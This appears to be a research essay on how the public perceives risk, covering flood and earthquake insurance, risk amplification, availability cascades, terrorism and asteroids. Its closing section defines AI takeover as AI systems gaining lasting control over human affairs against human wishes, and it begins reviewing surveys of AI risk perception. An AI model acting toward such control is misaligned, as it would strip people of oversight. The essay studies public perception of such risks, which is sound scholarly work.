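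Availability would also produce a sudden rise and gradual decline in insurance purchases after a flood. Gallagher found that people bought more insurance when another community in their television market flooded, even if their own stayed dry. The increase was about a third as large as in the flooded community and lasted six years. Distance from the flood made little difference once he accounted for television markets, and people responded just as much when the flooded community's flood history was very different from that of their own community. A careful learner would pay more attention to floods in similar places, so these results fit availability better than sensible learning.

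A threshold model could also explain the pattern, since a flood might raise some people's perceived probability above their threshold and a few dry years might lower it again. But if many uninsured people were just below their thresholds, a large local flood should have increased purchases much more than it did. Either most people's beliefs hardly change after a flood, or something else stops them from buying insurance.

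The response to Hurricane Helene also seems to have been weak. A year after the storm, the number of NFIP policies had risen by 4.4 percent in Florida and 2.4 percent in North Carolina but not in the other states it damaged, according to Insurify's *With National Flood Insurance Program Set to Expire, Fewer Are Buying Flood*. Rising premiums may have hidden some of the effect, and the figures exclude private policies.

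### Letting the policy lapse

Many people who buy flood insurance drop it within a few years. Michel-Kerjan, Lemoyne de Forges and Kunreuther (2012), in *Policy Tenure Under the U.S. National Flood Insurance Program (NFIP)*, followed every new federal policy from 2001 to 2009 for which they had complete records. The median policy lasted between two and four years. The table gives the share of policies still in force after various periods.

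| Year of purchase | New policies | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 841,000 | 73% | 49% | 39% | 29% |
| 2004 | 986,000 | 78% | 65% | 55% | 38% |
| 2006 | 1,299,000 | 73% | 59% | 48% | |

Flood insurance sales were unusually high in 2006, after Hurricane Katrina and two other severe storms. But the people who bought policies that year kept them no longer than other recent buyers, and more than half dropped them within three years.

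Moving house explains some of the lapses in coverage. About 15.6 percent of Americans had moved in the previous year, so if policyholders moved at the same rate, moving would account for a little over half of the policies that lapsed in the first year. But the median household stayed in one place for five or six years, longer than the median policy lasted.

Federal law requires many buyers in high-risk zones to have flood insurance, but lenders may check for it only when they issue the loan. Some households might drop their policies once the lender stops checking, but two studies don't suggest that this is the main reason people drop insurance. Michel-Kerjan and colleagues found that policies lapsed about as quickly outside those zones, where the rule does not apply. Resources for the Future's *Who Holds On to Their Flood Insurance* instead reports that people in floodplains keep their policies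 longer, and suggests that both the rule and the higher risk are responsible.

A fixed threshold does not easily explain these lapses. People who bought a policy voluntarily presumably thought the risk was worth considering, and one dry year gives them little reason to change their minds. They may be treating insurance as an investment that has failed to pay off. This fits another of the 2012 findings, that people who made a small claim in their first year tended to keep their insurance longer than people who made none. People with very large claims tended to give it up sooner, perhaps because they had to move.

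### After the Northridge earthquake

Memorable disasters may not have a lasting effect on insurance take-up. California's Northridge earthquake of 1994 cost private insurers $20.3 billion in 2009 prices, according to Michel-Kerjan and his co-authors. Yet United Policyholders' *Recent quakes push interest, sales of policies in California*, published after a later earthquake near La Habra, reported that only 10.6 percent of homeowners in the state had earthquake insurance. Insurers told an industry group that sales jumped after noticeable earthquakes, but this was anecdotal.

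The low rate may reflect how insurers responded to Northridge rather than Californians having forgotten it. An earthquake can make homeowners more interested in insurance, but it can also make insurers less willing to sell it, or lead them to charge more and cover less. Flood insurance is easier to interpret because the government kept selling it on nearly the same terms after each flood.

A fall in the number of earthquake policies can be misread as a fall in the share of homes covered. The California Earthquake Authority, the state's main provider of earthquake insurance, had about 32,000 fewer policies in 2025 than the California Department of Insurance counted in 2024. But the share of its member insurers' home policies that had earthquake cover rose slightly, from 11.05 to 11.08 percent, because those insurers also had fewer home policies.

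### Is the insurance too expensive?

Wagner found that flood insurance in high-risk zones cost about two-thirds of what owners could expect to receive in claims. According to expected-utility theory, everyone who dislikes risk should buy insurance at that price. Yet over 40 percent of homeowners did not buy it, and Wagner estimated that only about half would pay as much as their expected payout.

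It is unclear how much of a bargain this insurance is. Gallagher says that most homeowners paid 30 to 40 percent more than the NFIP's estimate of their flood losses. Much of the difference between this and Wagner's result comes from how they measured risk. Gallagher described how the NFIP set its prices, while Wagner used 17 years of actual claims, including those from Katrina. Without Katrina, average payouts in her data roughly equalled average prices, so that storm accounts for almost all of the subsidy she found. Even without a subsidy, a risk-averse person should still buy insurance if its price equals the expected payout.

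Price affects take-up, but not by much. Wagner estimated that a 10 percent increase in premiums reduces the number of policies by about 2.5 percent. At that rate, halving premiums would add only about a fifth more policies, though the estimate may not hold for such a large change. *What Drives Households to Buy Flood Insurance* (2014) also found fairly weak effects of price in Georgia, but Collier and co-authors found a strong response when the government cut one group's subsidy.

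FEMA's new pricing system, Risk Rating 2.0, bases each premium on the flood risk of the individual property. It raised about 66 percent of premiums in its first year, and Congress limits further increases to 18 percent a year for main homes. *Homeowners drop flood insurance as FEMA rates rise* (Frank, 2025) reports that nearly a quarter of a million households have dropped their insurance since the increases began, equivalent to about one in twenty of the remaining federal policies. The increases have clearly reduced take-up, but it was already low before they began.

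Prices may matter most to people with little money to spare. Insurance Business' *Booming private flood insurance hasn't solved America's coverage crisis* describes a study that found steep declines in coverage in lower-income communities. Wagner doubts that tight budgets explain low take-up in general, because incomes in high-risk zones are above average and premiums are only about 1 percent of the median household's income. She also argues that many uninsured people must be able to afford insurance, since take-up rises after floods. But the number of policies rises by 9 percent, which shows only that a small group can afford it.

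### Disaster aid and distrust

The expectation of government aid seems to explain only a small part of why homeowners go without flood insurance. After Hurricane Harvey in 2017, the average federal grant to a household was $4,400, while the average flood insurance payout was $117,000. Wagner calculates that these grants explain less than 15 percent of the gap between what uninsured people would pay for insurance and what they could expect to receive from it. To explain the whole gap, the grants would have to average $54,000, well over the legal maximum of $33,000. Homeowners also seem to have realistic expectations, since they predict that federal aid will cover about 10 percent of their losses.

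Distrust of insurers could matter a great deal, but it is harder to assess, and Wagner does not include it among her explanations. The homeowner who would pay about $1,274 for insurance against a 1-in-100 flood would pay only about $640, less than the fair premium, if they expected the insurer to reject half of all claims. People who have received a small payment may keep their policies longer partly because they have seen the insurer pay, but viewing insurance as an investment would also explain this.

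### Do people think their own homes are safe?

Wagner thinks mistaken beliefs about risk are an important part of the explanation. In one survey she cites, about 40 percent of people in high-risk zones were "not at all worried" about flooding in the next decade. That survey and others found that 60 to 70 percent of coastal homeowners underestimated their risk compared with FEMA's models and independent assessments of their properties. New Yorkers made a similar mistake about hurricane damage, according to Insurance Thought Leadership's *Reducing Losses From Extreme Events*, and only 20 percent of those whose homes Hurricane Sandy damaged had flood insurance.

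National surveys are less useful because many homeowners who say their homes are not at risk of flooding are probably close to right. In 2023, 64 percent of homeowners said this, according to *Record 2025 US Flooding Highlights Urgent Need for Flood Insurance* (2026), a press release from Triple-I, an insurance industry group.

Some evidence also indicates that people know more about their risk than this suggests. Bradt, Kousky and Wing (2021) studied places where flood insurance is voluntary and found that people were more likely to buy it when their risk was higher than the price reflected. Wagner found little sign of such private knowledge in high-risk zones. Collier and co-authors point out that no study has directly linked underestimating losses to going without insurance, though many researchers suspect it is a cause.

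### How much is left for a threshold to explain?

A homeowner who wrongly believes that the chance of a flood is 1 in 1,000 has good reason to turn down a $900 policy. If a neighbour correctly believes that the chance is 1 in 100, can afford the policy and trusts the insurer, but still refuses, a good explanation is that the neighbour disregards risks below some threshold of probability.

Two uninsured homeowners might both tell an interviewer that they are not at all worried about flooding, one because he thinks a flood is very unlikely and the other because he does not worry about anything with a 1 percent chance. Surveys of worry therefore cannot show how many people have a threshold probability below which they ignore a risk.

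About 40 percent of homeowners in high-risk zones are uninsured. If 60 to 70 percent of them underestimate their risk, the same share as among coastal homeowners in general, then roughly 12 to 16 percent of all homeowners in the zones are uninsured despite having a realistic view of their risk. Some of these are short of money or distrust insurers, which would leave fewer for a threshold to explain. But someone who puts the chance at 1 in 120 has underestimated it only slightly, and would still need another reason to turn down a subsidised policy.

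Wagner's figures also leave a limited part of the gap between willingness to pay and expected payouts for a threshold to explain. Ignoring a storm as extreme as Katrina could explain about 45 percent of the gap, disaster aid up to 15 percent, and people who would protect their homes better if they were uninsured up to 25 percent. These add up to 85 percent, although the last two figures are upper limits. The true gap is also wider, because people who dislike risk should be willing to pay more than their expected payout.

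A threshold may well explain why some people refuse even cheap insurance, but it probably isn't the main reason so few households are insured. A false belief that their own home is safe seems to matter more. A threshold is also less needed as an explanation outside the high-risk zones, where many people would be right to refuse insurance at the prices on offer.

### What gets people to buy

George Bernstein, who ran the federal flood programme in its early years, argued that people do not buy disaster insurance unless somebody makes them. He noted that fire insurance became common only after lenders required it. In 1973, after several years of poor sales, Congress required homeowners in flood-prone areas to buy flood insurance if they wanted a federally financed mortgage. According to Kunreuther and colleagues, by 1977 a much larger share of policyholders had bought their insurance because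 they had to.

Weak enforcement has limited this rule's effect. When northern Vermont flooded in 1998, 84 percent of homeowners in its flood-prone areas had no flood insurance, though the law required 45 percent of these uninsured homeowners to have it. Lenders often sell mortgages to banks in other parts of the country, which may not know about the flood risk or the rule. Gallagher calculates from government data that 97 percent of homeowners with flood insurance bought it by choice. If so, the rule in its present form adds very few policies, and we can learn little from its record about what a properly enforced rule would do.

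Wagner estimates that requiring all homeowners in high-risk zones to buy flood insurance could be worth $3,500 to $8,000 a year to each of them. She assumes that people's low willingness to pay is a mistake, and she relies on estimates of risk aversion from other kinds of insurance. The benefit would be smaller if Katrina made her estimate of the risk too high, or if people had good reasons not to buy insurance.

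Persuasion has had some success. FEMA began a large advertising campaign in 2004, and people typically kept policies bought between 2003 and 2006 for three or four years, compared with about two years for earlier ones. Michel-Kerjan and his co-authors credit the campaign, but the hurricanes of 2004 and 2005 must also have encouraged people to stay insured. The improvement had begun to fade by 2007.

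One proposal is to sell policies that last three, five or ten years and belong to the property rather than the owner. The policy would then continue after a sale, and the household would have fewer chances to drop it after a dry year. Longer policies would also take advantage of the short period after a flood when people are most willing to buy.

Kunreuther (2017) proposes a single homeowners policy that covers all hazards. This could help people with a threshold. Suppose that a house has a yearly chance of 1 in 100 of flooding, 1 in 200 of burning and 1 in 50 of losing its roof in a storm. If these risks are independent, the chance of at least one is

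$$1-0.99\times0.995\times0.98\approx0.035$$

or about 1 in 29. A homeowner with a threshold of 1 in 40 would ignore each hazard separately but consider insurance against all three together. Bundling would also help people who underestimate only their flood risk, because they would get flood cover along with the fire cover they already want. It would not help people who can't afford the higher premium, and insurers would have to be willing to sell the policy.

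In May 2026 the council carrying out the latest federal review of FEMA recommended moving some NFIP policies to private insurers. Several members of the public complained that it had not said how to get more homes insured.

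## Which features of a possible catastrophe win public attention?

Researchers can count how many people buy insurance after a flood, but they have no such record for a catastrophe that has never happened. To predict how people would respond to one, they have to work out which features drew public attention to other hazards, then ask whether the catastrophe could share them.

A feature of a possible catastrophe can raise fear, attention or demand for action. Fear is how worried people feel. Attention is how much they read, talk and think about a hazard, which news coverage and internet searches roughly track. Demand for action is what they want done about it, from new laws to public spending. The three often rise together, but handguns, for example, topped the 2013 risk ratings without much overall demand to make them safer.

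### How a small accident has large effects

In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down and released some radioactivity. Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988), in *The Social Amplification of Risk*, thought it unlikely that anyone would die from the release. But the accident devastated the company that ran the plant and led to stricter regulation and more opposition to nuclear power. A conventional risk analysis, which multiplies an accident's probability by its direct harm, would have left out nearly all of these effects.

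Kasperson and his co-authors proposed that society can amplify a risk somewhat as a stereo amplifies a signal. Scientists, agencies, journalists, activists and friends pass on information about the risk, and each strengthens some parts of the message and weakens or drops others. People then interpret the message and respond, for instance by protesting or avoiding a product. Their responses have further effects, which become news and start another round. When Switzerland recalled 200 tons of contaminated Vacherin Mont d'Or, rival French cheesemakers were pleased at first, but worldwide consumption of the cheese from all producers then fell by over a quarter.

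More information, more drama and stronger symbols should all amplify a risk. At Three Mile Island, for example, there were dramatic reports that a hydrogen bubble might blow the top off the reactor within two days. Public disagreement among experts can also amplify a risk, because it suggests that nobody understands the danger. Reassurance can backfire too. If regulators say that a contaminant in the water is a very small risk compared with others, people may conclude that the regulators don't care about them.

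The same process can make a danger seem smaller. Kasperson and colleagues cite radon, smoking, driving without a seat belt and aflatoxin, a potent carcinogen sometimes found in peanut butter. The framework can therefore accommodate neglect as well as alarm, but unless researchers can tell beforehand which risks people will amplify, they can fit it to whatever happens. Kasperson and colleagues do not claim to have a full theory, and they leave it to later research to find out whether public reactions can be predicted.

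### What an accident signals

An event's signal value, or how ominous it seems, is the most useful part of the framework for predicting reactions. A train wreck can kill many people but disturb few beyond the victims' families and friends, because people already know how trains fail. But a small reactor accident can alarm a whole country if people take it to mean that the operators don't understand or control the technology.

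Such a reaction can be quite sensible. Suppose someone thinks there is a 90 percent chance that a new type of reactor has one serious accident in every 10,000 years of operation, and a 10 percent chance that it has one in every 500. If the first 400 years of operation (across all the reactors) pass without an accident, the chance that the worse figure is right falls to about 5 percent. If there is exactly one accident, the odds in favour of the worse figure become

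$$\frac{0.1}{0.9}\times\frac{0.8\,e^{-0.8}}{0.04\,e^{-0.04}}\approx1.04$$

which is a probability of about 51 percent. (The 0.8 and 0.04 are the numbers of accidents to expect in 400 years under the two figures.) The best estimate of the yearly risk is then about 1 in 940 for each reactor, compared with 1 in 5,200 after a clean record, even if the accident hurt nobody. One more train wreck would hardly change anyone's estimate for trains, because the record is already so long. Newness therefore matters mainly after something has gone wrong.

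People can have a good reason to pay attention to a danger and still respond to it badly. After Three Mile Island, operators around the world shut down and restarted their reactors more often for safety checks, even though these are by far the riskiest stages of operation.

### Availability cascades

Kuran and Sunstein (1999), in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, explain how a worry can spread without much new evidence. The more people express it, the more easily it comes to mind and the more plausible it seems. Kuran and Sunstein's account combines two kinds of social influence. In an informational cascade, people who know little about a danger adopt what others seem to believe. In a reputational cascade, people go along with the common view in public, whatever they privately think, to win approval or avoid blame.

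An informational cascade can lead people to a false conclusion even when everybody reasons well. For example, a town's old waste dump might be equally likely to be dangerous or harmless. Each resident has private evidence that is right two times in three, and they give their opinions one after another. If the first two both say "dangerous", the third should agree even if her own evidence suggests the dump is harmless, because two pieces of evidence outweigh one. Everyone after her should also agree, so their opinions never reveal their private evidence.

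If the first two people disagree, their opinions cancel out and the next two start over. This assumes that anyone whose evidence exactly balances what they have heard goes by their own evidence. When the dump is harmless, both people in a pair are wrong one time in nine and both are right four times in nine. The town therefore ends up unanimously alarmed in one case out of five, and the same arithmetic gives a one-in-five chance that a town with a dangerous dump ends up unanimously calm.

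Kuran and Sunstein's longest example is Love Canal, an abandoned waterway near Niagara Falls, New York. Between 1942 and 1953 the Hooker Chemical Company filled it with more than 21,000 tons of chemical waste, covered the waste with dirt and sold the site to the local board of education for $1. A school and houses were later built in the area. The canal overflowed in 1976 after several unusually wet years, and the local press began reporting that residents feared for their health.

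In 1978 Lois Gibbs, a housewife who lived near Love Canal, started a petition and took it door to door. Kuran and Sunstein call her an availability entrepreneur, someone who tries to set off a cascade to advance a cause, whether selfish or not. She urged residents to report every possible symptom, even two extra pimples, and her group once took a child's coffin to the state capitol to stay in the news.

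That August the state's health commissioner declared an emergency, and the governor, who was facing a close election, agreed to relocate 239 families. In 1980 somebody leaked a study that found chromosome abnormalities in 11 of 36 residents. After residents took two federal officials hostage, President Carter ordered another 700 families relocated. Congress passed the Superfund law the same year, with $1.6 billion to clean up waste sites, and by 1994 it had allocated $13.6 billion. Reviewers later discredited the chromosome study, and follow-up studies by the state's health department found no abnormal health trends among the residents.

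Kuran and Sunstein's second example is Alar, a chemical that growers sprayed on apples to keep them on the tree longer and make them look better. In 1989 an environmental group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, calculated that Alar would give cancer to about 1 in 4,200 exposed preschool children. The television programme *60 Minutes* reported the estimate in front of a picture of an apple with a skull and crossbones. Schools stopped serving apples, and one caller asked whether to pour apple juice down the drain or take it to a toxic waste dump. The Environmental Protection Agency put the risk at 1 in 111,000, and later at 1 in 250,000. By then, apple growers in Washington State had lost at least $125 million, and the manufacturer had stopped selling Alar in the United States.

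### Did the public overreact?

Kuran and Sunstein think the public overreacted in both cases, but they acknowledge that David Rall and Philip Landrigan defended the Alar campaign as based on solid science. The environmental group's figures imply that Alar reached 20 to 26 million preschool children. Even a risk of 1 in 250,000 would mean about 80 to 100 cancers among them. A United Nations panel concluded that Alar was not dangerous to people, so the true number may be zero. Still, parents were not hysterical to think that better-looking apples weren't worth this risk.

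Hindsight also makes the residents of Love Canal look less reasonable than they were. Most of the reassuring studies came out after 1980. In 1978 the state's health commissioner called the site a "great and imminent peril" and published a report with "Public Health Time Bomb" in its title. Anyone who trusted the government had good reason to be frightened. The later evidence isn't entirely reassuring. *Reproductive outcomes among former Love Canal residents* (Austin et al., 2011) reports more premature births than expected among children born there before the evacuation.

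Kasperson and his co-authors object more generally that conventional analysis leaves out real harms, such as lost trust in institutions, and that amplification can bring official estimates closer to the full harm. I find this persuasive, but I think they go too far when they also deny that there is any "true" risk for society to distort, because the number of cancers that Alar causes does not depend on how anyone feels about it.

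Kuran and Sunstein accept that campaigns like these often do good by drawing attention to problems that people have ignored for too long. They also say that readers who think the evidence justified a particular response disagree only with that example, not with the general argument. That is fair, but because they chose their examples to illustrate regulation without sound evidence, the examples can show that cascades sometimes mislead people but not how often this happens.

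### Terrorism and climate change

After September 11, Americans were willing to support expensive measures against terrorism but were relatively indifferent to climate change. Sunstein (2007), in *On the Divergent American Reactions to Terrorism and Climate Change*, argues that people informally weigh the costs and benefits of acting, and that several features of terrorism made them favor acting against it. The attacks were easy to recall, and people were outraged at those responsible. The outcome was also frightening enough to distract people from its probability. Sunstein (2003), in *Terrorism and Probability Neglect*, suggests that terrorists understand this and exploit it.

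Climate change is gradual, and its worst effects seemed far off. Sunstein wrote in *Why the apathy on climate change?* that the idea of a warmer climate doesn't make people angry or disgusted. He predicted that Americans would support significant steps only if the costs seemed acceptably low, or if new information, perhaps from a striking incident, convinced them that they had much to gain fairly soon.

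Sunstein's comparison of terrorism and climate change cannot show which feature mattered most, because the two differ in nearly all of them. Ozone depletion is a closer match for climate change. He says people were easier to mobilise about ozone because they feared a huge rise in skin cancer. But manufacturers could replace the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer at a fairly low cost, so the easy remedy may have mattered as much as the fear.

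Heavy spending against terrorism is also not necessarily an overreaction. Terrorists, unlike floods, respond to defences, and a low death toll may partly reflect government spending on prevention. Future attacks could also be much worse than past ones.

Public support for intrusive antiterrorism measures fell after 2001. Cato Unbound's *The Path Well Taken* (2009) cites polls in which almost half of Americans in 2001 strongly agreed that the government must stop terrorism even if it intruded on some people's rights and privacy. By 2003, 30 percent did. A precedent may raise demand for action only while people remember it clearly, as with demand for flood insurance after a flood.

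### Driving instead of flying

Fear of terrorism may also have killed people. Kuran and Sunstein had a similar worry after TWA flight 800 crashed in 1996, killing all 230 people on board. Rumours of terrorism led to new airport security measures, although none of the evidence pointed to a bomb or missile. Kuran and Sunstein pointed out that by making flights slower and more expensive, the measures would encourage some people to drive, which is much more dangerous.

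After September 11, fear reduced demand for air travel by as much as 30 percent, according to an econometric study cited by Cato Unbound. Gigerenzer (2004), in *Dread Risk, September 11, and Fatal Traffic Accidents*, reasoned that road deaths should have risen if some of the people who avoided flying drove instead. He compared the last three months of 2001 with earlier years and estimated about 350 extra road deaths, more than were killed on the four hijacked planes. In 2006 he extended the period to a year and estimated about 1,500 extra deaths.

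About 42,000 people died on American roads in 2001, or roughly 10,500 every three months, so 350 extra deaths in three months is an increase of about 3 percent. A small change in the expected number of deaths can therefore change the estimate of extra deaths a great deal. After allowing for trends, weather and road conditions, *Driving Fatalities After 9/11* (Blalock, Kadiyali and Simon, 2009) estimated about 330 extra deaths a month in late 2001, and perhaps as many as 2,300 in all.

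Su and colleagues (2009), in *Driving Under the Influence (of Stress)*, questioned both the estimated number of extra road deaths after the September 11 attacks and the explanation that people were driving instead of flying. They found that fatal crashes and impaired driving had risen in the Northeast, and suggested that stress from the attacks had made people drive worse. Gaissmaier and Gigerenzer (2012), in *9/11, Act II*, replied that the increases in driving and deaths were related to how easy it was to drive in each state. Avoiding planes probably killed some people, but I would not put much weight on any particular figure.

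These deaths aren't clear evidence of probability neglect either, because some people who avoided flying may have considered the chance of more hijackings and overestimated it.

### The tragedy of the uncommons

Terrorism had many precedents before 2001, whereas Wiener (2016), in *The tragedy of the uncommons*, considers catastrophes too rare for people to learn about from experience. His title refers to the tragedy of the commons, in which people deplete a shared resource, such as a fishery, because each gains by taking more. According to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's summary of one of his lectures, *The Tragedy of the Uncommons*, societies can overcome this problem by learning from experience to act together.

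Wiener gives three main reasons why societies neglect rare catastrophes. The first is that people cannot recall an example, so the event seems unlikely. Sunstein and Zeckhauser make the same point about rare risks in general. The second is mass numbing, in which people's concern does not grow in proportion to the number of victims. The third is underdeterrence. The threat of punishment does little to discourage people from causing a disaster if nobody would be left to punish them, or if the damage would far exceed what they could pay.

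Wiener argues that the inability to learn from experience is a better reason for precaution than uncertainty, the usual starting point. A civilisation may not survive its first mistake, so it may have no chance to become safer afterwards, as airlines can after each crash. He also warns that precautions against one catastrophe can make another more likely, so they need careful analysis. He expects experts to worry more than the public about these risks, whereas Slovic and his co-authors found the opposite for nuclear power in 1979.

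Nuclear power also complicates the claim that people need a precedent. Two of the three lay groups in the 1979 study ranked it first, although no reactor accident had ever caused the mass deaths they feared. The atomic bombs dropped on Japan probably served as a substitute precedent. Kasperson and his colleagues mention mushroom clouds among the images people associate with nuclear energy. An unprecedented catastrophe may therefore get attention if it reminds people of something that did happen.

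The evidence that people respond more to an individual victim than to statistics is weaker than people often suppose. Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2007), in *Sympathy and callousness*, found that people gave more to a charity after reading about one hungry girl than after reading statistics about millions of people. Maier and colleagues, in *Revisiting and rethinking the identifiable victim effect*, repeated the experiment with about 1,000 people and did not find this difference. It would therefore be unwise to assume that people will care about a catastrophe only if they can identify an individual victim.

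### Asteroids

A large asteroid impact is a good test of these ideas because it would be catastrophic, nobody has lived through one, and astronomers can estimate its probability. Slovic and a colleague surveyed 200 University of Oregon students soon after *Newsweek* ran a cover story about asteroid impacts in November 1992. Only about a quarter had heard of the danger before. The students read seven pages of press coverage, then rated 24 hazards on 11 scales.

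The students gave asteroid impacts extreme ratings for being unknown, uncontrollable, catastrophic and distant in time. On the psychometric map, the first three qualities should make a hazard frightening. Yet the students ranked impacts only 14th for risk to the American public, above floods and air travel but below earthquakes and hurricanes. They modestly supported searching for asteroids, wanted more data before anyone built a defence, and mostly opposed putting weapons in space, even to deflect an asteroid.

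The researchers also asked the students what it meant that a civilisation-threatening impact can be expected every 300,000 to 1,000,000 years. Fifty-six percent felt that they didn't have to worry about it in their lifetimes, which is fairly reasonable, since the chance over 50 years is between 1 in 6,000 and 1 in 20,000. But 38 percent mistakenly agreed that no such asteroid would appear for thousands of years. A long average gap between impacts does not mean that the next one is a long way off. This mistake could also make an unlikely event seem like a problem for later generations, which may be how distance in time offset the more frightening features.

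*How a Near-Earth Object Impact Might Affect Society* nevertheless predicts a substantial public reaction to future impacts, partly because astronomers keep discovering asteroids and predicting near misses, and partly because the news media are so interested. Asteroid 2024 YR4 partly tested this prediction. Astronomers discovered it in December 2024 and thought it was 40 to 90 metres across, large enough to devastate a city. NASA's estimate of the chance that it would hit the Earth in December 2032 passed 1 percent in January 2025 and reached 3.1 percent on 18 February, then fell below 0.01 percent within a week.

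The estimate rose and then fell sharply because of how astronomers calculate it. Suppose they know only that an asteroid will pass somewhere along a line 1.3 million kilometres long that includes the Earth. The Earth is about 13,000 kilometres wide, so the chance of a hit is about 1 percent. If better observations halve the length of the line and the Earth is still on it, the chance doubles. If they shorten the line so that it no longer includes the Earth, the chance drops to almost nothing. A newspaper reader who saw only the rising numbers could easily have thought the danger was growing.

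Newspapers around the world called the asteroid a "city killer", and astronomers arranged to observe it with the James Webb Space Telescope. There was little sign of widespread fear, and many people joked about it online, but this evidence is casual, and I know of no good survey of how worried people were. Calm would also have been reasonable, since the possible impact was almost eight years away and most people lived far from the places at risk.

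### Imagining what has never happened

People may be able to imagine a catastrophe even if they can't remember one. In *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, Carroll (1978) asked some people to imagine Jimmy Carter winning the 1976 presidential election and others to imagine Gerald Ford winning. Each group thought the result it had imagined was more likely than the other group did.

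Imagining a threat can also make it seem less likely. In *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease*, Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues (1985) told students about an invented illness. Some read about familiar symptoms, such as headaches and muscle aches, and others about obscure ones, such as an inflamed liver. Students who imagined having the familiar symptoms thought they were more likely to catch the disease than those who had only read about them, but students who tried to imagine the obscure symptoms thought they were less likely to catch it.

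If the same is true of catastrophes, asking people to picture a vague or complicated disaster could make it seem less likely. A concrete story should make it seem more likely, even though each added detail makes the story less probable. These experiments are small and old, and they measured how likely people thought an event was, so they are weak evidence about whether imagining a disaster makes people want to prevent it.

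### Do people think extinction is uniquely bad?

Human extinction might get attention simply because it is so much worse than anything else. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) tested whether people see it that way, using a thought experiment adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Participants compared three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 percent of people, and one that kills everyone. They ranked these from best to worst in that order, then said whether the difference was greater between the first and second outcomes or between the second and third.

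Someone who cares mainly about the number of people killed should choose the first difference, because it involves four times as many deaths. But if the survivors could rebuild, only the second difference includes the loss of all future generations, so anyone who gives great weight to those generations should think that extinction is uniquely bad and choose the second.

About a quarter of people did so in the basic version. The share rose to a little under half when the catastrophe sterilised people instead of killing them, or when it affected zebras instead of humans. It was about half when the researchers reminded participants of the long-term consequences, and about three-quarters when the survivors would create a much better world. Schubert and his co-authors concluded that people usually focus on the immediate deaths and suffering.

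Participants thought that extinction was very bad and that humanity should try to prevent it. But these results suggest that adding "and nobody would survive" to a description of a catastrophe may raise concern less than a philosopher would expect. The answers may also reflect the actual views of participants who think future people matter less than living ones.

### Is there a limit to how much people can worry about?

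A new catastrophe may also have to compete with older worries. According to the "finite pool of worry" idea, people have a limited capacity for worry, so when they worry more about one thing, they worry less about others. Weber (2006), in *Experience-Based and Description-Based Perceptions of Long-Term Risk*, supports this idea with a study of farmers in Argentina. When a forecast made them more worried about the climate, they became less worried about political risks, although the political situation hadn't changed.

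The Covid-19 pandemic was a much larger test. Evensen and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of "finite pool of worry" and COVID-19 on UK climate change perceptions*, surveyed 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and again in June 2020. They found little sign that people had become less concerned about climate change. Concern about other hazards might have fallen, and the surveys may have missed a brief dip, but a pandemic should have reduced concern about climate change if any event could.

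Sisco and colleagues (2023), in *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry and Finite Pool of Attention hypotheses*, offer a way to reconcile these findings. During the pandemic, attention to climate change fell as attention to Covid rose, but people who worried more about one did not worry less about the other. News space and reading time are limited, but worry may not be, and an anxious person may worry about everything.

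### Comparing the features

How people respond to fear depends partly on whether they think they can do something about the danger. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum et al., 2015) combined the results of 248 samples and found that frightening messages usually made people somewhat more likely to change their attitudes, intentions or behaviour. The effect was larger when the message also described an effective response. Most of these messages concerned personal health, where a person can act alone, so the finding may not apply to disasters that only governments can prevent.

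The table gives a rough assessment of each feature, based partly on the earlier evidence about flood insurance, nuclear waste and the psychometric ratings.

| Feature | Fear | Attention | Demand for action | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precedent | Probably raises it | Raises it | Raises it for a few years | Fairly strong for floods, though a substitute precedent may be enough |
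| Vivid image | Probably raises it | Probably raises it | Mixed results | Moderate for judged likelihood, weak for action |
| Identifiable culprit | Raises perceived threat, partly through outrage | Probably raises it | Probably raises it | Moderate, mainly from comparing nuclear waste with radon |
| Nearness in time | Probably raises it | Probably raises it | Probably raises it | Weak, because the hazards compared also differ in other ways |
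| Personal victims | Unclear | Probably raises it | Disputed | Weak, since a large replication failed |
| Lack of control | Goes with higher dread | Unclear | Went with it in early studies, but less clearly in 2013 | Strong as a correlation, weak as a cause |
| Novelty | Mixed results | Raises it after an accident | Can raise it after an accident | Moderate for accidents, weak otherwise |
| Available remedy | Unclear | Unclear | Raises it | Moderate for personal health, weak for public policy |

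## Do AI takeover and sudden jumps in AI capability have those features?

In an AI takeover, AI systems gain lasting control over human affairs against human wishes. A capability jump is a large increase, within weeks or months, in what AI systems can do. A jump could make a takeover more likely by leaving people less time to notice the danger and respond, but either could happen without the other. AI systems could gain control gradually over decades, and a jump might have only harmless results, such as better mathematics.

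AI takeover and sudden jumps in AI capability need separate scores because they share only some of the features that draw attention to a hazard. Ideally the scores would come from people's ratings of each scenario. People have rated AI in several studies, but in most of them they rated something much broader or more ordinary than either scenario.

### Ratings of AI in general

The Basel Risk Norms include "artificial intelligence", but Hussain and colleagues describe the pattern across the whole list rather than AI's position on it. They finished collecting ratings in October 2022, shortly before ChatGPT's public launch, so respondents could not have used the chatbot when they rated AI. Respondents saw only the name of each risk and had to decide for themselves whether "artificial intelligence" meant, for example, a robot in a film or a spam filter.

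*Perceiving Digital Threats and Artificial Intelligence* (Carbone, Marcatto and colleagues, 2025) gave participants a definition. It asked 300 Italian workers, about half of them in IT, to rate seven digital hazards on nine scales much like those of 1978. Generative AI was the only hazard that scored high on both dread risk and unknown risk. Most of the others, including malware and phishing, scored high on dread risk but low on unknown risk.

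The workers nevertheless rated generative AI and internet browsing as the least risky of the seven. This is surprising for a hazard in the most alarming corner of the map, especially since, for each hazard, people who dreaded it more also tended to think it riskier. The descriptions probably explain much of the low rating, because they had the workers compare a tool with several crimes. Carbone and colleagues described generative AI as software that creates images, text and video, with ChatGPT as an example, but they described identity theft and malware by the damage they do.

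They were also not rating what criminals do with the tool. Neither ratings of AI in general nor ratings of AI-enabled fraud measure how people see takeover. Someone could dread a scammer using a cloned voice to ask their mother for money and still think takeover is absurd. RAND's *U.S. Adults' Perceptions of Six Possible Global Threats and Hazards* comes closer because it lists harms from AI alongside nuclear war and supervolcanoes, but "harms from AI" could mean many things besides takeover.

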